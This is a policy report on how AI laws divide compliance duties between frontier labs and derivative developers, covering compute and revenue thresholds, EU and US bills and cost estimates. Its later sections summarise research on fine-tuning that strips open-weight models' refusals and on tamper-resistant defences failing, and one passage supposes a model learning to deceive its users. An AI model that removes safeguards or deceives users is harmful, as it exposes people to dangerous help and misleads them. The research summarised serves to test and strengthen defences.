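# How AI rules divide the compliance burden between frontier labs and small developers who build on their models

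## What derivative developers do and how AI rules decide who must comply

Laws on general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT or Claude, place duties on the companies that develop them. The compliance burden is the staff time, testing, legal advice and paperwork needed to meet those duties. A few companies, the frontier labs, train the most capable of these models from scratch. Many more people and firms, the derivative developers, take a model that someone else trained and adapt it for their own purposes. A law that regulates "developers" must specify which of them it covers. Most lawmakers have done this with thresholds, so that a duty applies once a measurable quantity, such as the computing power used in training or a company's yearly revenue, passes a set value.

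Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with frontier labs in mind. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) observe in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that regulators and scholars have paid far less attention to developers who modify models than to those who first train them.

### From the lab to the user

Several parties usually handle a model before it reaches its users. The lab rents or buys computing power, gathers data and trains the model. It then sells access directly or passes the model to a host, a service that stores models for download or runs them for customers. Hugging Face is the largest public site for downloads, while Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure run models on their own machines. Derivative developers take the model from the lab or the host, change it, and offer the result to businesses or the public. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example,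 trains models and also runs a store for applications that others build on them.

The chain from an original model to its latest derivative can have many links. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which descended from which. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations, many of them made by outside developers. Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives on the site by August 2026, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. These counts overstate the number of people who alter how a model behaves. Of the 18 direct descendants of IBM's model, 13 were quantizations, which are copies that store the same parameters with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Still, *Economies of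 Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

The lab that trained the original model knows what data and how much compute it used and how the model did in the lab's own safety tests, but it cannot foresee every change others will make. A derivative developer knows its own data and purpose but often little else, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, it may weaken a safeguard without noticing.

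How much a lab or a derivative developer can do about a problem depends on the form of access. Some labs keep the model on their own computers and let customers reach it through an API, a connection for sending requests and receiving answers. Such a lab can monitor the traffic, decide which kinds of fine-tuning to allow, and cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the derivative developer can examine the model far more closely and change whatever it likes, but the lab loses most of its oversight. Other forms of access fall between these two, so *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a matter of degree.

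Hosts have information that nobody else has. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, notes that hosts can count downloads or queries, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it. But hosts mostly depend on the uploader's description, the model card, to know what a model contains. Laufer and colleagues found a card for only 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. Cards tend to get shorter from one generation of derivatives to the next, and licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes in breach of the original terms. Users at the end of the chain normally see the model's answers and very little information about the model itself.

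### Ways of changing a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The long first phase of training, called pretraining, uses trillions of tokens and accounts for most of the cost of an ordinary model.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset, typically to make the model better at one task or to change its tone. Some methods update every parameter. Others freeze the original parameters and train a small add-on called an adapter, which takes less memory and computation. Continued pretraining resumes the broad training of the first phase, using a large new body of text to teach the model a whole field or language. It differs from fine-tuning mostly in scale, and there is no sharp technical line between them.

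A project at Thomson Reuters, the legal information and news company, shows how far a derivative developer can go. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a technical team of at most three dozen people retrained all the weights of an open-weight Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, in several stages. The team never had more than 368 high-end chips at a time. The paper puts the cost of the final training run at under $450,000 and the cost of the whole development, including staff, experts and experiments, at about $40 million.

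In distillation, a developer trains a model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer does not need the teacher's weights, because answers from an API are enough, and the two models need not share any parameters. A student can seldom surpass its teacher, which is partly why Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation.

Many businesses that build on a model change none of its parameters. They write instructions for it, connect it to a database, or filter its answers. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose defining the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system as the model plus everything around it, including the interface. The distinction matters legally because several laws give model makers and system makers separate duties. People also disagree about borderline cases.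 Williams and colleagues count a firm that adds only outer software as a downstream developer, while this report uses "derivative developer" for those who change the model.

### What brings a duty into force

Training compute is the most common trigger. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOPs, while US laws mostly start at 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists several practical advantages of using compute. Developers can estimate it before training begins, which gives them time to prepare, there are accepted ways to measure it, and the data centre operator may be able to check the figure. But compute is a crude proxy for danger, because it does not reflect how widely people use a model, and improved methods keep lowering the compute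 needed for a given level of ability. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) adds that any fixed threshold will cover more models each year, at a growing rate. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), compute thresholds remain useful as a first screen at the training stage but are not a way to govern what happens to a model afterwards, which is when derivative developers do their work.

Whether a compute threshold covers derivative developers depends on which compute the law counts. If it counts only the compute they add, almost no one who fine-tunes a model will reach a threshold meant for labs. If it counts the original training run plus all later modifications, anyone who further trains a model already above the threshold is covered, however little compute they add. A law can also measure the degree of modification by comparing the new training compute with the original. The European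 Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) take this approach, with an indicative threshold of one third of the original compute.

Rules can set thresholds by development spending instead of compute. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million. Spending is harder to compare across companies because the total depends on which costs one includes. The Thomson project, for example, cost $450,000 counting only the last run, or $40 million counting everything that led up to it.

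Rules can also decide who must comply by company size, measured by revenue or number of employees. Size is easy to establish, and this test spares small firms directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* nevertheless advises against generic size tests, because a small company can produce an influential and possibly risky model (the report's example is DeepSeek in China), and a large company in another industry may be covered because it is trying out AI in one department. The objection is weaker when size is only one of two conditions, as in a law that covers companies only if they exceed a revenue threshold and are responsible for a model above a compute threshold. Who must comply then depends largely on what "responsible for" means when a company did not train the original model.

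Finally, a law can base its duties on use. It may count users, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or single out certain purposes, such as deciding whom to hire. Use is more directly related to actual harm than compute is, but it becomes known only after release, which is too late for duties about how the developer trained the model.

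### The duties and their cost

Four kinds of duty recur in these laws. Documentation is a record of how the developer built and tested the model, for the authorities or for firms that build on it. A published safety framework sets out which severe risks the developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. In an incident report, the developer tells an authority that something has gone wrong. In an audit, an outside party checks the developer's claims. A derivative developer can readily document its own change, but documenting or auditing the whole model is harder because the lab holds much of the necessary information.

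The duties also differ in whether their costs are fixed. An incident report costs little until there is an incident, but a developer has to write and maintain a safety framework whether it has ten customers or ten million. Much the same is true of learning what the law requires. These fixed costs take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If a framework and a yearly audit together cost $300,000, that would be 15% of revenue for a start-up that takes in $2 million, but 0.0015% for a lab that takes in $20 billion.

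Real costs rise somewhat with a developer's size, since a lab with many models has more to document and auditors charge more for bigger jobs. But they would have to rise ten-thousandfold to burden the lab in this example as heavily as the small developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that disclosure is fairly cheap because companies already produce much of the information for internal purposes. That is plausible for a lab with a safety department, but a firm of three people may have no such documents and would have to produce them for the regulator.

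### Estimating compute, and four cases

A simple formula gives the approximate training compute of a language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct the model. In its guidelines, the European Commission uses the formula to estimate that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

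The result is an estimate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a usual range of 5 to 8 for the factor, and the Commission accepts an error of 30%. The formula also assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only some of them. The Qwen model that Thomson Reuters started from uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters at a time, so counting them all would overstate its compute by a factor of about 23. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts only active parameters. It applies the same formula to fine-tuning and counts repeated tokens each time, so two passes through 50 million tokens count as 100 million.

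The total also depends on which compute is counted. The European Commission's measure of cumulative compute includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even data the developer discards. It excludes compute used for safety testing and for training the teacher of a distilled model. Much of a distilled model's ability can therefore come from compute that is not counted in its total.

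Four invented cases illustrate the differences in scale. Cases A and B start from the same open-weight model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Case | Who | Compute of the original model | Compute added | Cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A hobbyist who fine-tunes on 100 million tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | At most 4.2 × 10^19 | About 6.3 × 10^24 |
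| B | A start-up that continues training on 500 billion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^23 | About 6.5 × 10^24 |
| C | A travel company with revenue above $500 million that fine-tunes a larger open-weight model | 2 × 10^26 | Tiny beside the original | Just over 2 × 10^26 |
| D | A site that hosts the three results | None of its own | None | None of its own |

The hobbyist's figure is a maximum, because training an adapter would take less compute. Even that maximum is only 1/150,000 of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. On those assumptions, the hobbyist needs at most about 24 hours on one chip, the start-up needs around 118,000 chip-hours, and the original model took about 3.5 million. The start-up's training is a serious expense for a young company, but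 it adds only a thirtieth to the original model's compute.

The travel company wants a model that answers questions about bookings. Its AI project is small, but both the company and the model it starts from are large. The hosting site has not trained any models, and most of its information about the three models comes from what their uploaders chose to write on the model cards.

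## Three views on who should carry the burden

The hobbyist, the start-up and the travel company described above all change a model that someone else trained. People who agree that frontier labs should have legal duties still disagree about what duties these three should have. Some think thresholds already divide the burden correctly, because they place duties on the companies with the most capable models and the most money and exempt everyone else. Others think the rules favour large labs even when they exempt small developers, who still depend on the licences and releases the labs choose. A third group worries more about safety than fairness. They argue that if nobody who modifies a model has any duties, one round of fine-tuning can undo safeguards that the law required the lab to build. These groups overlap, and Dean Ball, an American policy researcher who later joined the White House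 Office of Science and Technology Policy, has supplied arguments to both of the first two.

### Thresholds as a way to spare small developers

The European Commission says its treatment of fine-tuning balances innovation and regulation. In its published answers on the AI Act, it argues that a modified model is not necessarily a new one, so whoever modifies a model should not automatically inherit all the duties of the company that trained it. A modifier takes on a provider's duties only above the one-third threshold, and even then has to document only its own changes and new training data. The original provider must tell firms that build on its model what the model can and cannot do. This strengthens the Commission's case, because the lab pays to produce information that a small firm would otherwise have to discover for itself. The Commission's reading guides its own enforcement but does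 not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Compute thresholds also make the regulator's job manageable. Caputo (2025) notes that governments can see which companies are scaling up pretraining by tracking the resources they use, and can roughly predict a model's abilities from the compute that goes into it. They can then concentrate on the large companies best able to bear the burden and leave users alone. Caputo also warned, in early 2025, that pretraining might be losing its place as the main source of progress. Even if pretraining continues to improve models, a threshold based on it measures only part of what lawmakers care about once other methods contribute a large share of a model's ability.

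California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, adds a test of company size. Its most demanding duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay that criticised the bill before it passed, quotes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need more legislation. On this reasoning, the revenue threshold is a starting point. Other lawmakers have taken a similar approach. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), three states had laws requiring frontier safety frameworks by August 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law.

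Supporters in Congress present the exemption as a benefit in itself. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. The bill would require audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, and would replace differing state rules with one national standard. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

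The announcement *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Obernolte wants to keep pace with the technology "without undermining American innovation", and Trahan wants independent oversight of the largest developers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, addresses smaller developers most explicitly. He says the bill ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development, so that smaller innovators can build new technology instead of navigating "unnecessary federal red tape". That test would suit the travel company, which has large revenue but a small AI budget. Congress has moved slowly on AI, however. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

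Size tests still face the objection that a small company can build a risky model. As *More on SB 53* puts it, "A 10^26‑FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." Supporters of thresholds can reply that every workable threshold is a proxy, and that a regulator with few experts will achieve more by watching a handful of companies closely than by watching thousands badly. This reply is strong for models trained from scratch, because hardly any small company can afford to train one at this scale. It is weaker for modified models, because a small company can get most of the abilities of a very capable open-weight model for the cost of fine-tuning it.

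### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, share the aim of concentrating duties on a few companies but think lawmakers have attached those duties to the wrong thing. They propose a law that would apply to any company that spent more than a set amount, for example $1 billion, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They leave open what the law should require, which could range from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

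Their main complaint about compute thresholds is that technology has already made them outdated. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small version almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training, yet it beat many frontier models of the day at mathematics and coding. Models of this type also perform better when they use more computing power while answering, which a training threshold does not count.

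Even total training compute is hard to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count compute used in runs that failed and restarted, or in learning that continues after release. Each question has several defensible answers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect different states to choose different ones. Companies would then have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold, and regulators would have a reason to audit the companies' calculations.

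A law that attaches duties to models must also define when a changed model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question by having companies above the spending line report regularly on everything they train, store or deploy. The question would matter much less to derivative developers, since a firm below the line would have no duties under this law, whatever it built. Thomson Reuters, for example, spent about $40 million on its legal model, which is 4% of the suggested line.

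Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI labs with banks. Drug regulators can examine one product at a time because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous through something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI lab might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its systems, or combine two models that are each fairly safe alone. Rules written for individual models would not cover most of these risks.

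One objection is that a lab could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, as they do in banking and labour law, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham would be easy to spot. They have more trouble with the possibility that dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They say that rules for the largest labs would still be useful in that case, and that society should strengthen its critical infrastructure against attack. But they admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate all the other developers, a group that includes nearly all derivative developers. The proposal therefore settles who pays for compliance but does not reduce the risk from modified models.

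### How exemptions can still favour large labs

An exemption removes the direct cost of compliance, but critics of SB 53 argue that the law still indirectly burdens small developers and companies that would like to compete with the labs.

Legal uncertainty is one of them. *More on SB 53* says flatly that the bill places no obligations on firms that fine-tune someone else's model. A commenter asked where the bill says so, and quoted a clause that counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model" toward the compute total. On one reading, a company that fine-tunes a very large model therefore counts as having used more than 10^26 operations. The revenue test exempts the hobbyist from the heaviest duties on either reading. The travel company has no such protection and would have to pay a lawyer to find out which reading is correct.

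Contract terms are another. The version of SB 53 that the essay examined required a new transparency report for each substantially modified version of a frontier model, but didn't specify who had to have made the changes. The essay warns that a lab might be fined for changes made by someone it had never heard of, and proposes a one-sentence amendment to rule this out. A lab that feared such liability could forbid large modifications in its licence. Williams and colleagues, who support some duties for labs, also warn that a lab that must answer for later modifications may prohibit them outright. They also point out that a contract can make either side pay for legal claims. A start-up that accepts a lab's standard terms is unlikely to have much say in which side pays.

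Open-weight releases could suffer most, because a lab loses most of its control once people have downloaded the weights. If the law required labs to police modifications, the simplest way to comply would be to stop releasing weights. Developers who build on these models would then have fewer to choose from and would depend more on the labs that sell access. This is a prediction, and how labs responded would depend on how strictly the law held them responsible for what others do.

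The revenue test may also lead large companies to license models from the labs instead of training their own. It counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI, and the essay cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. A bank or hospital chain of that size would take on new duties if it trained its own frontier model, but not if it licensed one. The essay concedes that this will change few decisions for now, since most such companies would license a model anyway to save money.

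Finally, an exemption may not last. The essay advises small firms to plan as though theirs will "narrow or vanish" once that is politically possible, and predicts that California will later regulate large companies that customise other people's models. The legislature's own finding about smaller developers gives this some support. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year without any amendment, and Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects it eventually to reach smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

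Defenders of the exemption can easily reply that small developers are better off with it than without it. The essay accepts much of this, granting that compliance programmes are expensive and that sparing small firms may stop the law from becoming a barrier that protects incumbents. It also objects both that the exemption distorts competition and that the state may take it away. These objections are in tension, and they are consistent only because the essay holds that SB 53 costs more than it is worth for companies of every size. Someone who thinks the risks are serious will see the same indirect costs as reasons to draft the law more carefully.

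### Regulating uses instead of development

Many people who distrust thresholds on development would rather regulate how people use AI. Hobbyists could then train any model they liked and would be responsible only for what they did with it. Advocates argue that this leaves developers free to experiment and directs the law at actual harms, many of which are already illegal, such as fraud.

Ball distinguishes two policies that share this name. He supports the first, enforcing existing law after someone has done harm, which places little burden on honest firms. The second requires preventive paperwork from anyone who uses AI for certain purposes. He fears that too much of this would unduly burden firms across the whole economy that already have to obey consumer and liability law.

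The leading example is Texas HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to jobs or to services such as banking and education. The bill defined a decision so broadly that small steps toward a larger choice might count. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. Because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, the business might have to write an impact assessment of its use of social media.

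That example is weaker evidence than it seems. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say the bill exempted business users that the US Small Business Administration classes as small, so a small employer would probably have had nothing to write. Their argument is stronger for medium-sized companies and for small developers, because the exemption they describe is for users. A three-person firm that fine-tuned a model to rank job applicants could have had to produce the full set of documents, and its customers would also have sent it their questions.

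Ball and Ramakrishnan add that firms using AI would have had to answer technical questions that can puzzle even specialists. They think some firms would have given up on AI and others would have left every decision about it to senior management, slowing the scattered experimentation through which people across the economy learn to use a new tool.

Use-based rules also come too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to tell and may be the ones deceived. Ball gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based system, the police would have to pursue each case, while the developer would have little or no duty to prevent more fraud.

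The choice between preventive rules on use and enforcement after the fact matters more to small firms than the choice between regulating use and regulating development. Enforcement after the fact costs them the least, but it makes no one responsible for prevention. Preventive rules on use give that responsibility to companies that often know the least about the model. Many derivative developers would have duties under rules on both development and use, because they modify a model and then deploy it.

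### Covering the people who modify models

Williams and colleagues start from the safety problem. A lab may train its model to refuse requests for help in acquiring chemical weapons, and a derivative developer may train the refusal away, so the rules for labs achieve less than lawmakers intended. Williams and colleagues describe three responses, which a government could combine.

A government could directly regulate developers who modify a model. It might require them to register, update the lab's documentation, test the modified model or replace safeguards they had damaged. A regulator could then act against the person who made a dangerous change, and well-meaning developers would know their legal duties. But the regulator would have to supervise a very large and varied group. Start-ups facing high costs might leave the market, and others might ignore the law if they thought enforcement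 unlikely. Some would lack the access they needed to test the model properly. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there are enough experts to produce and check safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use) for every modified model.

A government could instead make labs responsible for anticipating modifications. Labs would test what happens when someone alters their models, vet customers who want to fine-tune, monitor those customers, and leave a margin of safety for changes they cannot foresee. This approach keeps the number of regulated companies small, and many labs already do some of this work. But the regulator has no direct authority over the person who modifies the model. A lab could even set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law bars the lab itself from doing. Labs might also store customers' conversations for long periods to prove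 they were monitoring them. Most of these measures are impractical for open-weight models.

The lightest response adds no regulatory duties. Governments would publish voluntary guidance and clarify tort law, which lets people sue someone whose lack of reasonable care has harmed them. Tort law can deal with harms no legislator foresaw, and it costs developers little unless harm occurs. But a victim may find it very hard to prove that a particular modification caused the damage, and guidance may have little effect on thousands of developers with limited time and money.

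Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, and would require labs to consider modifications to their models wherever a law already makes them manage risk. They would regulate modifiers only if modified models caused enough harm despite these measures. They also sketch such a law, which would apply only to changes to models it already covered. A modifier would have duties if it knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or if it had some other reason to think the change might create unacceptable risk. Such reasons would include a warning from the lab or a large gain in ability on tasks relevant to a dangerous field. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce it.

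With a legal threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, the hobbyist and the start-up would be outside this scheme because their original model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The travel company's model would be inside, but the company would owe nothing if it left the safeguards alone and had no cause for suspicion. The scheme is lenient toward small developers, but it would not cover one that damages safeguards by accident, since that developer has not acted knowingly and may see no reason to worry.

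### Counting fine-tuning above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, try to close a narrower gap. A company with a model just below a compute threshold could keep training it on general data, call this fine-tuning, and end up with a model as capable as one above the threshold. A law that ignores fine-tuning would miss this case, but a law that counts every operation would also cover ordinary fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pretraining and is too common for a regulator to track. They propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or over several combined.

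The figure comes from a search for the smallest amount of extra compute that reliably makes a model better. Pistillo and Villalobos measure improvement by test loss, which is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text more accurately. Using data from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how performance grows with compute, they put the random variation in loss at about 1%. An improvement of about 2% would therefore stand out from the noise with 95% confidence. They take loss to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the compute has to grow by a factor of

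0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. They argue that the rule would spare individuals, research centres and small organisations because of the price of compute. They estimate that training at 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, so 15% of that compute would cost about $15 million.

The proposal was written for President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which has since been rescinded, but a future law could use the same method. The proposal is one of several attempts to define how much added compute should matter. The table applies four of these attempts to a model trained with about 10^26 FLOP, using the same cost estimate.

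| Who drew the line | When a modification counts | Added compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Above one third of the original compute | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | From 3 × 10^25, if it also costs over $10 million | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Above 15% of the original compute | 1.5 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| Williams and colleagues | At perhaps 10% of the legal threshold, as one warning sign among several | 10^25, if the threshold is 10^26 | $10 million |

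The highest threshold is only about three times the lowest, and all of them are far above the share of compute small developers add. Even the start-up added only about 3% to its model's compute. For now, the choice among these thresholds hardly affects small firms, although more of them will gradually be able to reach each one as compute prices fall.

A more serious doubt is whether added compute is the right measure. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute. Their formula describes training on general text, while fine-tuning uses data chosen for a purpose and may achieve more with less compute. A detectable drop in loss also does not reliably indicate danger, and removing a safeguard requires no new ability. The 15% rule would catch retraining under another name, as they intended, but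 not a developer who uses little compute to remove a model's refusals.

Distillation is harder to fit into any such rule, because much of the student's ability comes from the teacher's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a saving of up to about tenfold, so a law might treat a student trained with 10^25 FLOP as if it had used 10^26. This would cover much smaller firms than the 15% rule would. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the compute used to train the teacher but excluding open resources. The exclusion would presumably help a small developer who distills an open-weight model, but one who distills a closed model would have to count the teacher's compute, which would add a lot to the total.

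### The facts in dispute

Several of these disagreements depend on checkable facts, the most basic being how much risk a modification adds. If fine-tuning that uses little compute adds little risk, exempting it is harmless and the gap that worries Williams and colleagues is small. If it reliably removes safeguards or adds dangerous skills, none of the compute thresholds in the table will help much.

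The claim that thresholds spare everyone else has to be tested partly against the law in the EU, the United States, China and South Korea, including what each requires of sites that host models. A developer who is legally exempt may still receive demands through the site that stores its model or the lab that supplies it.

Estimates of what compliance costs a small AI developer would show whether the exemptions protect firms from a serious expense or a minor one. Most AI rules are new, so older laws offer better evidence about competition. Privacy law can show whether a general rule strengthened the largest companies, and finance and labour law can show whether firms limit their growth to stay below a size threshold.

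Critics of the labs also suspect that large companies helped write rules they could easily comply with, a claim that would need to be checked against lobbying records and the history of the bills. Even a well-targeted duty may leave the regulator knowing less than before if developers respond by moving abroad, releasing models anonymously or not registering.

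## How much risk a modification adds

Critics of compute thresholds argue that modifying a model with little compute can matter as much as the training run that produced it. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. A derivative developer can make a model more capable or weaken the original developer's safeguards, and can do either by accident. For example, a firm that improves a model's chemistry skills for drug research may also make it more useful to someone making poisons.

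The critics' claim holds much better for safeguards than for capability. Small modifications removed the safeguards of every open-weight model in the largest recent comparison, but a well-funded attempt to add dangerous skills had only modest success.

### Adding dangerous abilities

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, a team at the company tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The team simulated an attacker who had expert staff, OpenAI's own training methods and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

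In biology, the modified model scored much higher on several tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it was more capable. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model from the same year, by one point on one test and trailed it on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit.

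Extra training in cybersecurity barely improved the model's performance. Its small gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of its failures to general weaknesses that the training did little to fix, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

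According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that neither modified version reached OpenAI's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had an interest in this result, since it was deciding whether to release the model. Wallace and colleagues also concede that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better. gpt-oss had already been through extensive training of the same type, so the modifications probably had less to add than they would in a model with less of that training.

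A weaker model does seem to have more room to improve. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning closed about 40% of the capability gap between an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and a frontier model in one hazardous field. This is a large gain for a modification, but it leaves the smaller model well behind.

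Both results fit the usual view, summarised by Pistillo and Villalobos, that fine-tuning can help a great deal with narrow tasks but seldom raises general ability much. The abilities a small developer can reach therefore depend mainly on which model it starts from. Narrow gains can still be dangerous, and they can cost little by the standards of the law. Even OpenAI's simulated attacker had a budget below $10 million, and reaching the lowest of the proposed modification thresholds for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $10 million.

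### Removing safeguards

Several 2023 studies cited by Williams and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training, sometimes without the user intending it. Developers have since released many better models, and researchers have proposed dozens of defences, but the problem remains unsolved.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of modification. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. They counted a modification only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Under the most damaging modification, every model scored above 0.74, including five versions that other researchers had trained to resist such changes.

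These results are worst cases, because the team searched through many settings and reported the most harmful result. High compliance also doesn't necessarily mean real danger, since a model with 8 billion parameters may agree to explain how to make a weapon but get the explanation wrong. But larger models can also be made to comply. OpenAI's team brought the refusal rate of gpt-oss-120b close to zero with little loss of general ability.

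The hobbyist in the earlier example could remove the model's safeguards by accident. The lab would probably never know, because it has little oversight once people have downloaded the weights.

Some models have few safeguards to remove. In July 2026, two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the Chinese model Kimi K3. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network. A rule aimed at people who remove safeguards would not prevent attackers from using a model like this, because they can use it without modifying it.

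### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Hossain and colleagues distinguish defences by when they act. Defences that work during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards require control over the fine-tuning process, so for open-weight models, only defences that the original developer builds in before release can help.

One such defence, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training so that the model learns to keep refusing afterwards. Another, SEAM, aims to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that both fail against simple attacks. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that defences of this type mostly fail when testers try many variations. Researchers often report that their own defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but according to a review that Hossain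 and colleagues cite, outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model has less to reveal if it stops refusing harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with biological knowledge useful for both research and weapons, and found that the filtered models appeared to resist a greater amount of hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried.

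The results for gpt-oss are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the model's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without the halving. Partial reduction may be too weak. Wallace and colleagues also think an attacker might restore some of the missing knowledge through further training. Still, only the original developer can filter the model's original training data, and doing so would protect against careless modifiers as well as malicious ones.

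### Image models made to depict real people

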